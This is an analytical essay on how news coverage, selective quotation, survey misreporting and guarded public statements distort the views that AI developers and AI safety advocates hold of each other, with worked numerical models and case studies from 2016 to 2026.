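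Developers still have some grounds for the complaint. Amodei thinks people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theoretical stories turn out to be wrong. Field found that safety researchers were slightly less familiar than other experts with technical machine-learning concepts, but the comparison rests on about ten people, and two of the four concepts were specialised.

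Advocates who want to understand the sceptics also have less to read. According to *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), the media have covered scepticism widely, but it has received little rigorous academic treatment. The paper reconstructs three common sceptical arguments, including one about the checkpoints at which people could intervene before a catastrophe. An advocate who has heard that argument only as "we can just turn it off" knows only a crude version of it, as does a developer who has heard of instrumental convergence only through stories about evil robots.

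Developers may dislike the texts advocates use to explain their views. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by others in their field and complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and a lack of evidence. They gave the lowest ratings to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI, which effective altruists tend to like.

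One commenter on the study objected that it seemed to take the arguments for granted and treat the problem as a matter of presentation. Another said that the popular pieces were less direct about existential risk. If so, a developer could read the most appealing introduction and still not encounter the argument that most worries its author.

Some safety researchers blame their own field for this. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and asked about the community's biggest mistakes. Eight thought that it was too insular. Two wanted more contact with academia, because researchers publish much of their work only on the community's own forums, where it gets less peer review and academics are less likely to see it. Two others complained about jargon such as "x-risk" and "p(doom)", which can make the field sound like a cult. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thought that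 many safety researchers misunderstood human values because they didn't consult social scientists. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that some of the insularity was meant to keep out people whom insiders considered stupid.

Asking experts about mistakes invites complaints, and those who didn't mention insularity may not have considered it a problem. Some also defended the field's habits. Evan Hubinger said that early researchers relied on theory because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

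Nine of the 17 thought the field relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, pointed out that modern AI gets its abilities from enormous amounts of data and doesn't resemble the calculating agent that early theorists imagined. If an AI system does seek power, Bernardi argued, it may have learned to do so from people. Developers who refute the coffee robot example haven't answered this argument, which advocates can't explain if that example is the only one they know.

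## How news reports select and shorten positions

Developers and safety advocates who never read each other's work still come across each other's views in the news, and news reports can change those views considerably. Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks the industry should be ready to slow down if AI systems start improving themselves faster than people can check them. The engineer spends twenty minutes explaining this to a reporter, who has also interviewed four colleagues with less striking opinions and leaves them out. The article quotes only one sentence from the engineer, "we may need to slow down", and an editor turns it into the headline "AI engineers want slowdown". Other websites copy the story. A safety advocate who sees only the headline may wonder why these engineers still work at AI companies.

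Nobody in this example lied, and the quotation is accurate.

### A model of selective quotation

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the choice of quotations can matter. A hundred safety advocates and a hundred developers each have a position between 0 and 10, where a higher number means a stronger wish for slower AI development. Reporters quote most people once, but they quote the advocates at 9 and the developers at 1, who say the most striking things, five times each.

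| Position | Advocates | Quotations from advocates | Developers | Quotations from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6.2 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

People at the extremes make up a fifth of each group but supply more than half of its quotations. A reader who treats the quotations as a fair sample therefore sees a gap of about 4.9 points between the groups' averages. The real gap is 2.4 points, so the other 2.5 points are false polarization.

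If reporters quote the extremes *k* times as often as everyone else, the gap becomes:

*gap the reader sees = (4 + 8k) / (4 + k)*

The reader sees a gap of 3.3 points with *k* = 2 and 6 points with *k* = 10. Giving both sides equal space doesn't narrow this gap. An article that quotes one advocate at 9 and one developer at 1 is balanced but still shows a gap of 8 points.

Shortening positions adds a separate error. Suppose headlines have room only for "wants a slowdown" or "opposes a slowdown", with the dividing line at 5. The typical advocate is at 6 and the typical developer is at 4, so headlines would put them in opposite camps even though they are only two points apart.

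Nobody appears to have counted how often reporters quote people with extreme views in the AI dispute, so the factor of five is only a guess. Readers who know that newspapers favour strong opinions may discount what they read, which would make the error smaller. Scott Alexander complained in 2015 that articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, which suggests that *k* was above 1 but doesn't show how far above.

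### Etzioni's poll of 2016

In March 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) send 193 of its fellows, senior people in the field, a one-question survey on when "we" would achieve superintelligence. The survey included Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records the 80 answers, a response rate of 41%.

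| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result that September in MIT Technology Review, under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to the subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat.

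Etzioni had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence, not whether they saw it as a threat. In their reply in MIT Technology Review, Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained that Etzioni had described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that anyone who expected superintelligence later than that did not see it as a threat. Russell is one of the best-known people worried about superintelligence, but he had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so by Etzioni's reasoning he was not worried about it. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by the same reasoning, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

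Only the 20 people who answered "never" had ruled out a danger from superintelligence. Any number of the other 60 could have seen it as a threat, so the poll was consistent with any share from 0% to 75%.

Unlike Etzioni, Bostrom had asked researchers directly about harm, in an earlier survey of the 100 most cited people in AI. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Dafoe and Russell don't say how many people replied, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes far milder than extinction.

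The two surveys hardly conflicted on timing. FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom led, reported in a summary that a detailed comparison found similar results. FHI had a stake in this, and Dafoe was one of its research associates, although his byline in MIT Technology Review lists only Yale. But the similarity is easy to believe, since most people in both surveys expected a long wait. Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. That headline would also have overstated the results, because people can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

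In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. He did not address the objection that a date doesn't indicate a level of concern.

Both articles also appear under second titles. AI Impacts cites Etzioni's as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which is softer but still about a threat. The reply appears both as "Yes, We Are Worried" and as "Yes, the Experts Are Worried". The second version attributes the worry to experts in general, although the reply has two authors.

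### What became of a 5% median

The most widely reported figure from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, published in January 2024, was the median researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. A median is easy to misreport. If five researchers put the chance at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5%, even though their estimates range from 0% to 50%.

| Description of the five answers | Correct? |
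|---|---|
| The median researcher gives a 5% chance | Yes |
| Most researchers give at least a 5% chance | Yes, three of the five do |
| Researchers give a 5% chance on average | No, the mean is 13.2% |
| Most researchers give a 5% chance | No, only one does |
| 5% of researchers expect extinction | No, none of them thinks it more likely than not |

A reader who remembers only "5%", "researchers" and "extinction" can easily make the last mistake. It also does the most damage to relations between the two groups, because the reader comes to believe that one researcher in twenty firmly expects extinction, when in fact much of the field is modestly worried about it.

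IFLScience reported that "the mean prediction" was 5%, but that figure was the median. The mean was 16.2%, so the article made researchers sound about a third as worried as they were by that measure.

FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) gave the figure correctly in its headline, but the article reported that almost 58% of respondents "said there's a 5% chance", when they had said at least 5%. At least 38% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more, so roughly two-thirds or more of this group had given an answer at least twice as high as the one FOX 9 attributed to them. FOX 9 credited the findings to the magazine New Scientist, so it may have been working from someone else's summary. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), published the same day, kept the qualifier "or greater".

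People who want to alarm an audience also make mistakes. According to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the creators of a lecture on the dangers of AI falsely stated three times that half of more than 700 leading researchers put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. The 738 respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. The 10% probably came from the most worrying version of the extinction question, which was about losing control of AI and which only a random part of the sample saw.

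A reporter can also quote a survey figure correctly but leave out the survey's other findings. Scientific American describes the headlines of early January 2024 as versions of one claim, that there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In the same survey, most researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

Scientific American's article concentrates on the survey's critics. It quotes only one of the 2,778 researchers who took part, Tim van Erven, who regretted participating. That is reasonable for an article about criticism, but readers can't tell from it whether most participants had objections. The headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is firmer than the subheading, which says only that the survey "may have been biased".

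Other surveys lead to optimistic coverage. Tech Brew (2025) reported on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which 54% of researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. It warned readers that the researchers had answered the previous summer, before reasoning models arrived. A developer who reads Tech Brew and an advocate who reads FOX 9 could each be well informed about one survey and believe the other person's figures are invented.

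### The July 2026 statement in the headlines

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in case society had to buy time. The statement did not ask for development to be slowed right away.

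*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, opened by saying that top staffers had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI development. The second paragraph gave the actual request, so readers who stopped after the opening learned something different from those who read one more sentence. Local stations took the story from CNN's wire service, and the same headline appeared on the websites of ABC7 in Los Angeles and ABC11 in Raleigh-Durham. Someone who saw it on all three sites might have counted one report as three.

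The word "employees" was also broad. TheZvi reproduces a count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that puts the signatories at about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Another version spread through the news agency AFP, whose *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) said the signatories wanted the government "to help slow down the release of the most advanced AI models". The statement mentions model releases only once, to note that work to monitor them is already under way. Journal du Net's *IA : plus de 1 100 salariés d'Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta et Google* (2026) then printed almost the same phrase in French, in quotation marks, as the employees' request. The quotation closely matches AFP's paraphrase but nothing in the statement, so Journal du Net seems to have presented a reporter's summary as the signatories' own words.

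Many reporters described the request correctly. In Bloomberg's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Metz and Ghaffary wrote that the signatories want help to set the pace of development "if needed". Nolan wrote in Fortune that the statement did not call for any company to slow down at the moment, and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and found that "they don't want a pause". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the request correctly in three fewer words than CNN's headline, so a shortage of space doesn't explain CNN's wording either.

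An article can also get the main point right but a detail wrong. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that the statement "is not a call to pause AI development". It then attributes a warning against "a mindless race" to Dawn Song of Meta, but Laura Weidinger of Google wrote it. The statement's website puts each name below its comment, so Song's name appears just above Weidinger's comment, and someone probably matched the comment to the name above it.

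TheZvi complains that many opponents of the statement also ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down now, whether or not they had noticed it. An advocate who took the CNN headline literally would have expected the signatories to stop work. A developer who opposes any slowdown would have counted more than a thousand colleagues as opponents, although some had signed only because they wanted a plan.

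News reports also tend to treat an old opinion as new. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted an extinction estimate of over 10% in September 2026, many people took it for a blunder or marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that influential figures had been giving similar estimates for years, including Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance at 10% to 20%. Readers who first saw the view that week could easily have thought Anthropic had just changed its mind.

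### Studies of AI coverage

Errors in individual headlines don't show how the press covers AI as a whole. The largest relevant study is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers gathered articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model picked out 12,385 articles that described at least one harm and sorted the harms into seven categories. On a test set of 300 harms, its sorting closely matched the researchers' own.

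In the American articles, the most common category was social, economic and environmental harm, at 37%, followed by malicious use at 31%. Safety failures and limitations made up 20%. That last category includes both extinction caused by an AI system and chatbot mistakes, so extinction featured in at most a fifth of the American coverage of AI's harms.

Developers tend to remember the coverage differently. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many computer scientists in the private sector complain about relentlessly negative stories that focus too much on "killer robots". The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton once called the coverage "sensationalised crap". Such stories exist, but the counts don't support the idea that they dominate. People may remember one article about killer robots better than four about jobs.

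Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles, left-biased outlets | Share of articles, right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Stories in the same category could differ considerably between outlets. On safety failures, left-biased outlets wrote about weak systems, such as a chatbot whose crude guardrails people can easily break. Right-biased outlets concentrated on powerful systems that might wipe out humanity or escape its control. Two readers could therefore agree that the press is full of worries about AI safety but have different kinds of failure in mind.

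This contrast is supported by examples rather than counts, and right-biased outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. The researchers could download fewer than a fifth of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so the sample underrepresents subscription newspapers.

In a smaller study, *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen had three trained coders read 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. The coverage was mostly cautious and dealt more with present uses than with distant futures. Articles had a more positive tone when the only people they cited on an AI tool were its developers or sellers. This fits the idea that the choice of sources affects the tone, but the kind of article could also explain it, since a reporter covering a product launch will probably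 call the company and write something positive. The sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't include the coverage that most people have in mind today.

*Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes research on the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found less hype than they expected and more drama, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over a technology that the papers treated as unavoidable. All three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to AI. In the quotation model, that would mean quoting one of the extremes even more often, so critics of the press don't all want the same correction.

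None of these studies measured what readers concluded about the two groups. No published experiment appears to have tested whether stories about conflict over AI make readers overestimate how far apart developers and safety advocates are. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing some people an article that quotes the extremes and others an article that quotes typical members of each group, then asking everyone to guess both groups' average views.

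Van Erven told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction is a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) reports that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether stories about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms and concluded that they do not. If they are right, developers and advocates who resent each other's press coverage compete for public concern less than they suppose.

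### The case for the press

Reporters can fairly answer that the conflict is real. In the model, the two groups differ by 2.4 points, and an article that quoted only people at 4 and 6 would leave out the 40 people who disagree most. Similarly, a report of the average opinion would not describe either of two people who signed the July statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", so CNN's headline describes his position well. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good and signed because a plan is better than panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

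Leaders' views also matter more than average ones for many purposes. A decision by Dario Amodei to delay a training run at Anthropic has more effect than the private opinions of a thousand academics. Lab chiefs have also predicted the speed of AI progress better than the typical expert, who underestimated it. If a newspaper had given every researcher equal space, its readers would have expected slower change than actually occurred.

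This defence works for articles about what companies will do, but not for articles about what "AI researchers" or "AI experts" think, because a chief executive is only one of many such people. Nor does power explain everyone reporters quote often, since some of the most quotable people on both sides don't run an organisation. The defence also doesn't excuse wrong numbers or invented quotations.

Positions are sometimes hard to report accurately because the people who hold them word them ambiguously. TheZvi, who admires the July statement, thinks its phrase "address emerging risks" is ambiguous on purpose, because fewer people would have signed a plainer version. Some signatories may have been thinking of security problems like OpenAI's recent one, and others of the end of humanity. A reporter who has to explain the phrase in one sentence must choose one of those meanings or repeat the ambiguity.

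## Public statements that are more guarded than private views

An accurate quotation can still mislead readers about what someone thinks, because the speaker may have held something back. An engineer whose savings are mostly company shares has a reason not to call the company's product dangerous. A chief executive has to think about investors, customers and regulators. Safety advocates have reasons too, since a politician who hears them predict the end of the world may not agree to meet them again.

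Guarded statements can make two groups look further apart or closer together, depending on who is being guarded:

*gap the public sees = real gap + amount developers hold back − amount advocates hold back*

Suppose advocates privately put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and developers put it at 10%, as in the surveys of safety leaders and AI researchers. If developers say 2% in public and advocates give their real estimate, the public sees a gap of 23 points instead of 15. If advocates also understate their estimate by 8 points and say 17%, the gap returns to 15, but both groups have misled the public. Public statements could also overstate private views, and some critics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger for marketing.

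### Granovetter's threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why people with similar views can behave very differently in a group. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be doing something risky before that person will join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 30 waits for 30 others.

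Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as law-abiding citizens with a single troublemaker.

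The rule behind both outcomes is:

*number acting next = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number acting now*

The process stops when the number of people acting stops changing. The outcome can be just as sensitive to small changes when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25. About six people out of 100 ended up acting when the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was just under 12.2, but nearly all of them did when it was slightly higher.

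The same rule could apply to AI company employees deciding whether to speak publicly about risk. Their thresholds would depend on what they could lose, such as shares they don't yet own or a visa tied to the job. Imagine two labs that each have 100 researchers, all of whom privately put the risk at 20%. One lab has thresholds from 0 to 99, and the other is the same except that nobody has a threshold of 1. All 100 researchers at the first lab give public warnings, but only one at the second does. An outsider who counts warnings will wrongly think the first lab's researchers are far more worried than the second's.

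In real companies, unlike in the model, some people's statements count for more than others'. A warning from the chief scientist might reassure more employees about speaking up than fifty warnings from junior staff. Thresholds also can't be observed until people act, so the model can explain almost any outcome afterwards but is of little use for predicting one.

### The statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, made it easier for employees of frontier labs to speak by letting them sign together and withhold their names if they wished.

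The signatories asked for US help in developing tools to pace automated AI development, not for an immediate slowdown or pause. In the text TheZvi reproduces, they say every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

A copy of the list from the day of publication has 1,134 signatories.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
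| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Of these people, 867 gave their names and 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. The total passed 1,200 the next day and had reached 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about the statement.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. For example, if all the members of a book club secretly want to stop reading a long novel, they may carry on for months because each believes the others want to finish it, until somebody speaks up at a meeting and corrects that belief.

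Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, made a similar point in a comment on the statement. He thought people in China, the United States and the labs could coordinate once they saw that the others also thought they needed to slow down. In Granovetter's model, each signature also brings colleagues with higher thresholds closer to speaking.

However, Klingner attributed a stronger view to the signatories than some of them hold. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed but doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks the most likely outcomes are good, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who works in operations at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. The list therefore made it common knowledge that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it didn't show how frightened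 they are. Only 70 of the 1,134 signatories left a public comment.

Signing was also voluntary, so the list doesn't show what share of all staff agree with the statement. Some employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with it, others may have agreed but feared the consequences of signing, and others may never have seen it.

For the same reason, the numbers by employer can't show which lab's staff are most worried. Anthropic's staff supplied almost half of the signatures, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders also signed. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore hardly defying management, and some may have felt expected to sign. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed too, and TheZvi reports that OpenAI responded by saying that the world might one day need to pace AI progress. Even so, 267 people withheld their names. Some may have feared for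 their careers, while others may just have wanted to avoid calls from reporters.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The July signatories included Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Readers could not have told from his signature alone that he felt so strongly.

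Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

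Colleagues soon supported much of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. But Hubinger also believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", while Coxon had accused it of acting irresponsibly. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

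Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, came closest to confirming the claim about executives when he wrote, in a personal capacity, that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, leaders who sound calm in public probably do so for some reason other than believing the danger is small.

Support also came from outside Anthropic's safety teams. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). A few days later, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). However, Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary,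 while Amodei's plan for pacing development would not halt training.

Anthropic's own response was milder than its employees' posts. In City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". When CNN asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to a follow-up post in which Hubinger explained that present models pose little danger of this kind, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *'Gambling with our lives'*, report. (They also reversed Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk, giving it as under 10% when he had written over 10%.)

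Coxon was worried about future models, so pointing to present ones doesn't answer him. He told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), that AI was safe for people to use today. The spokesperson's statement and Hubinger's posts can all be true, but the statement alone makes Anthropic seem less worried than the posts alone do.

### How well the evidence supports Coxon

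Most of the replies confirmed that people at the labs fear a catastrophe. The replies are much weaker evidence that leaders disguise their fear in public, because a colleague can agree about the danger without having compared what executives say in public and in private. Hubinger, Marks and Benton also work on safety, so they are probably more worried than a typical employee.

Coxon named nobody and quoted no private conversation in his claim about executives. He had spent three years in the industry but only four months at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a rise in the company's value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he worried about what pressure would make companies do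 later.

Reporting by Axios offers some independent support. Axios had been talking to dozens of people inside the labs for months, and found them "increasingly spooked". But it doesn't name most of them, or compare what each of them said in private with what they said in public.

AI leaders have publicly acknowledged some of the danger. Time reported that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In February 2026, Amodei told the New York Times that something would probably go wrong with someone's AI system, "hopefully not ours". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own warning two days before Coxon resigned.

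Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have honestly signed the 2023 statement. If executives do hold back, they are more likely to hide how worried they are than the fact that they worry. Measuring the difference between their public statements and private views would require confidential answers from the same executives.

Companies can also be less cautious in private than in public. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, complained about tech companies that say one thing publicly and then pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

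Both companies plan to sell shares to the public, so their executives may not want to frighten investors. But Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that US rules require companies to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in a prospectus before a listing. A company's lawyers might therefore insist on a plainer warning than its press office would choose.

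### Why colleagues spoke this time

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings but drawn far less attention. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 received 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 received about one million. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days.

One explanation is the threshold model, under which Coxon was willing to speak alone, Hubinger spoke once one colleague had, and others followed once two or three had. The July statement could have made speaking up easier by showing employees how many of their colleagues shared some of their concerns. paddo favours this kind of explanation and cites Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal views they had kept to themselves once others do.

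Lichtenberg thinks the timing also helped. The public had turned against the AI industry's data centres earlier in 2026, and by September, polls found that more than 70% of Americans opposed having one built nearby. Coxon therefore had a more receptive audience than Leike or Sharma.

Lichtenberg also describes a less flattering kind of cascade, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and can make agreement look much wider than it is. In Granovetter's model, too, the hundredth person to speak may be admitting to an old fear or just following the crowd. The first few speakers are better evidence because they have less of a crowd to follow. Hubinger endorsed the warning within a day, under his own name and while still working at the company accused in it.

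### Advocates who ask for less than they want

Safety advocates face a similar choice. A blunt prediction of extinction can create opponents and reduce an advocate's influence, while a modest request may lead to a law. Someone who believes that humanity's survival depends on persuading politicians could even consider it a duty to sound moderate.

In one documented example, some signatories of the July statement wanted more from the government than it requested. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, commented that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. He signed the weaker request because he thought showing broad agreement was valuable. Nolan called the statement's language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that this might reflect the political climate in Washington. Clyde's comment is public, but an official who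 read only the statement would not learn what he wanted.

Other people don't say publicly how likely they think a disaster is. *Varieties of doom* describes a decision not to give a p(doom) in public "on consequentialist grounds", that is, because of the effects it might have. Part of the reason was that "doom" covers several morally different outcomes, which a single number would blur. That is sensible, but when careful people refuse to give a number, the public hears estimates only from those willing to give one.

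Some advocates think their colleagues should be blunter. In the 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged people to say what they actually believe, especially if they work in AI policy. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an advocate who seems ashamed of a fear encourages others to dismiss it.

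Asking for less than one wants can also damage trust between the two groups. Suppose an advocate asks a developer to support outside audits, and the developer later finds a post by the advocate calling for a ban on training larger models. The developer may then suspect that every modest proposal from safety advocates is a first step towards a ban, even when it comes from someone who wants only audits.

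### When the most severe advocates stand for everyone

Advocates who state their views openly are much easier to remember. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for governments to ban frontier AI development. If some countries refused to join, he wanted others to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to a passage quoted in *williamkiely's shortform*. The passage puts Yudkowsky's p(doom) close to 100%. Of the 59 safety leaders who published their estimates in 2026, none went above 95%, and half said 25% or less.

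Two months after the airstrike remark, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction risk, which asked only that the risk be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The call for airstrikes and this much milder request both came from people worried about AI, but critics often describe them as one group. Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, called AI safety critics "a cult".

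Amodei also wrote in broad terms about "doomerism", although he shares many of the same fears. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that it had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and complained that it was often expressed in exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He added that real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi points out that a widely read summary of the essay nevertheless presented Amodei as the reasonable person between two extremes. That portrayal leaves out the many safety advocates whose views are close to his.

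These examples show that some prominent people speak of safety advocates as a single extreme group, but they don't show how many developers believe this. Advocates may get a similar impression of their own community from its loudest members, which would help explain why the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey overestimated its hostility to capabilities research.

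## Guesses about the other side's motives

People who suspect the other side of guarding its words will also wonder why. If its stated reasons seem absurd, a hidden motive can look like a better explanation, and the disagreement then shifts from the facts to the other side's character.

Suppose a mechanic tells two drivers that their brakes need replacing, although both cars feel fine. Both drivers think that 10% of mechanics are dishonest, and that a dishonest one would say this half the time. One driver thinks an honest mechanic would say it about a car that feels fine only 2% of the time. The other knows that brake pads can wear out without the driver noticing, and guesses 30%. Each driver can then work out how likely it is that this mechanic is dishonest:

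*chance of dishonesty = d × s / (d × s + (1 − d) × h)*

Here *d* is the share of mechanics who are dishonest, *s* is how often a dishonest one would make the claim, and *h* is how often an honest one would. The first driver gets 74% and the second gets 16%. The two drivers trust mechanics equally in general and differ only in how reasonable the claim sounds to them.

A developer who knows AI risk only from films may think that hardly any sensible person could believe in it, and so suspect that a rival company's warning is a trick. Safety advocates who find the case for danger overwhelming may suspect that a developer is calm because of money, since they think no informed person could honestly reject that case. Both suspicions tend to last because people seldom study the arguments of someone they think is lying.

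After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, many critics of the AI industry immediately speculated about motives. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes mostly left-leaning critics who reflexively answered, "They're just trying to scare us." The writer shared some of their suspicion but thought this response came too easily to people who already distrusted the industry.

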